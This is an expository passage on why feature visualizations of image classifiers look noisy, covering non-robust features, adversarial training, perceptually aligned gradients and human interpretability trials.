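Leftover starting weights can't be the only source of noise in synthetic images. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ordinary networks with weight decay, and unconstrained searches still produced images that looked meaningless.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that networks learn faint patterns that help to classify photographs but that people don't notice. Suppose certain scattered pixels are on average 0.01 brighter than normal in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. One such pixel is almost useless, but an average over thousands of them could identify the animal. Darkening each of these pixels by 0.02 in a photograph of a cat would be hard to see and would make their average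 typical of a dog.

Their definitions make this exact. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a feature f be any function of the image, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. The feature is useful if

E[y f(x)] > 0

and it is robust if it stays useful when an attacker adds the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min y f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

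The main experiment tests whether such features exist in real data:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Change the photograph very slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Put it in a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. If the changes exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network should learn nothing useful from them.

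| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, same target for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups many ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dog, bird and insect. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time on either dataset. The last row is the most convincing because the visible objects there consistently point to the wrong answer, so a network that learned from them would do worse than guessing on the test photographs.

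Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial example comes from non-robust features. They mention Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that a new network learns nothing from. Leftover noise and informative noise can therefore both exist. Removing leftover noise from a feature visualization is harmless because that noise has no effect on real inputs, but removing a non-robust feature hides something the unit uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as networks rely on non-robust features, an explanation can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network.

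Researchers disagree about how meaningless these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls them "always noise-like and meaningless to humans". *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them respond to small patterns entangled with recognisable ones, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. People also have some sense of what the networks detect. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), participants in one study guessed which label a computer would give to adversarial images, and did much better than chance on most of them.

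A researcher could separate the two kinds of noise by training many copies of a network from different random starts and averaging their unconstrained images for the same class output. Leftover noise differs from copy to copy, so it should cancel, while a pattern from the data should survive if the copies learn it in the same form.

### Networks trained to resist small changes

An adversarially robust network learns from images that an attacker has already altered. Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the error after the worst change of length at most ε:

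minimise E[max L(x + δ, y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where L is the error. For a linear unit, the worst change runs directly against w and lowers the unit's margin (its output in favour of the right answer) from y(w·x) to

y(w·x) − ε‖w‖

The penalty depends on the whole length of w, so training now favors removing the leftover noise. In the game-screen example with ε = 0.5, the penalty lowers a real screen's margin from 1 to −0.79, so the model misclassifies it. Without the noise, the margin would be 0.5. Adversarial training also discourages non-robust features, since the attacker can reverse them. It should therefore make images cleaner whichever kind of noise is responsible.

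Engstrom and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 networks. They maximised single activations in the last hidden layer, starting from noise or random photographs, without the usual image priors. Ordinary networks often produced images that resembled the starting image or contained patterns that were hard to make out. Robust networks produced recognisable features, such as stripes or red limbs, and a given unit produced the same feature from different starting points. These features also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast on Restricted ImageNet, including for a faster form of adversarial training that computes each attack in one step instead of seven.

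Engstrom and colleagues also visualized an ordinary VGG16, the standard network whose images they considered best, using random shifts and rotations as image priors. They found the images much less recognisable than those from the robust network without any priors. All of these are judgements by eye, though the difference seems large.

They described images from the network trained on the nine broad classes of Restricted ImageNet as "nearly identical" in quality to those from the network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. This suggests that the number of classes matters little once a network is robust. But Restricted ImageNet still contains a great variety of photographs, so the comparison doesn't extend to digits or games.

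### The test with people

The human trials by Zimmermann and colleagues are a stricter test than judging by eye. In these trials, synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 helped participants more than those from any other network except GoogLeNet, but dataset examples helped far more.

With dataset examples, the robust network scored about the same as the others, so its units themselves were probably not much easier to understand. Its advantage seems to come from the search depicting those units better, which would make sense if adversarial training mainly removes patterns that the search would otherwise exploit.

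The study used the usual recipe with random transformations to make every network's images, so it doesn't test the claim that robust networks need no priors. It shows that robustness helped even with the standard remedies, though it includes only one robust network.

### Why robust gradients look like pictures

Robust networks tend to have perceptually aligned gradients, meaning gradients that highlight parts of an image that people consider relevant. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) try to explain them in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that real images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, inside the space of all possible images. A network is off-manifold robust if noise pointing away from this surface changes its output much less than noise along it.

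Their first theorem links this property to the gradient, and for small noise the reason is simple. Let g be the gradient at a real image and g_off the part of it that points off the surface. Random noise with variance σ² in every direction changes the output by an average squared amount of about σ²‖g‖², and the off-surface part of the noise accounts for σ²‖g_off‖² of that. The ratio is

‖g_off‖²/‖g‖²

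which is also the share of the gradient's energy that points away from real images. A network that ignores such noise must therefore have a gradient that runs along the surface, and a step along it changes the image into something close to another real image. In the linear example with game screens, the ratio is 92%.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods for increasing robustness, each at many strengths. They used an autoencoder to estimate the surface, and measured how closely each network's gradients resembled those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. They describe three regimes:

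- With weak robustness, networks were accurate but more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it, and their gradients looked like noise.
- With moderate robustness, networks remained accurate, became less sensitive off the surface, and had the most image-like gradients.
- With excessive robustness, networks also stopped responding to changes along the surface. Accuracy fell sharply and the gradients became less image-like again.

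More robustness is therefore not always better for legibility. The experiments fit the theory well, but they concern gradients at real photographs. Activation maximization usually starts from noise, far from the surface, where the theorem doesn't apply. The images that Engstrom and colleagues made from noise suggest that robustness improves legibility there too, though nobody has fully explained why.

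Srinivas and colleagues also distinguish the parts of an image that help determine its label from the parts that don't. They added the letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network. Ordinary MNIST has no such distraction, because the whole digit matters and the background is blank. A dataset with many varied classes may also have none, since even the background can be a clue to the class. In both cases, a good gradient would not single out any part of the image.

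Recent work uses these gradients to edit and generate images. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust ImageNet networks to change a photograph gradually and realistically until a classifier's prediction changes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains a robust classifier to steer an image generator.

### More faithful or only more legible

Engstrom and colleagues argue that their images are more faithful because no prior shaped the search. The images still depend on a human preference, because the researchers trained the network to ignore changes they had chosen. This has an advantage over using a prior in the search, because adversarial training changes the network itself, so a clean image may represent the network accurately.

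An image made from a robust network describes only that network. Robust networks usually lose some accuracy because they give up non-robust features. Someone who trained a robust copy of an ordinary classifier and studied the copy's images would therefore miss the non-robust features that only the original uses.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret that an ordinary classifier's gradients can be changed arbitrarily without affecting its error or accuracy. Adversarial training makes this harder because its attacks depend on the gradient. An image from a robust network should therefore be more closely tied to the network's behaviour on real photographs, which is another argument for its faithfulness.

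That tie weakens with distance from the training images, because adversarial training limits how fast the output can change within a small distance ε of each image, while a search from noise travels much further. Geirhos and colleagues built altered networks with components that switched on only during a search. The training objective would not directly prevent a robust network from having such a component, provided it stayed off near every training photograph.

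The human test is the best evidence that robustness improves faithfulness as well as appearance, because participants predicted responses to real photographs. But they chose between extreme examples, and the harder version of the test didn't include the robust network.

A way to measure how much freedom a network leaves, without having to judge pictures, would also help. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes studying the set of all images to which a network gives a class more than 90% probability, and relating the number of dimensions of this set to robustness. Comparing this number across networks trained on digits, games and photographs could show which data leave the most room for meaningless images. The threshold would need adjusting for a fair comparison, because robust networks typically give a probability of only 60 to 70% on CIFAR-10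 photographs that they classify correctly, whereas ordinary networks often give 95% or more.
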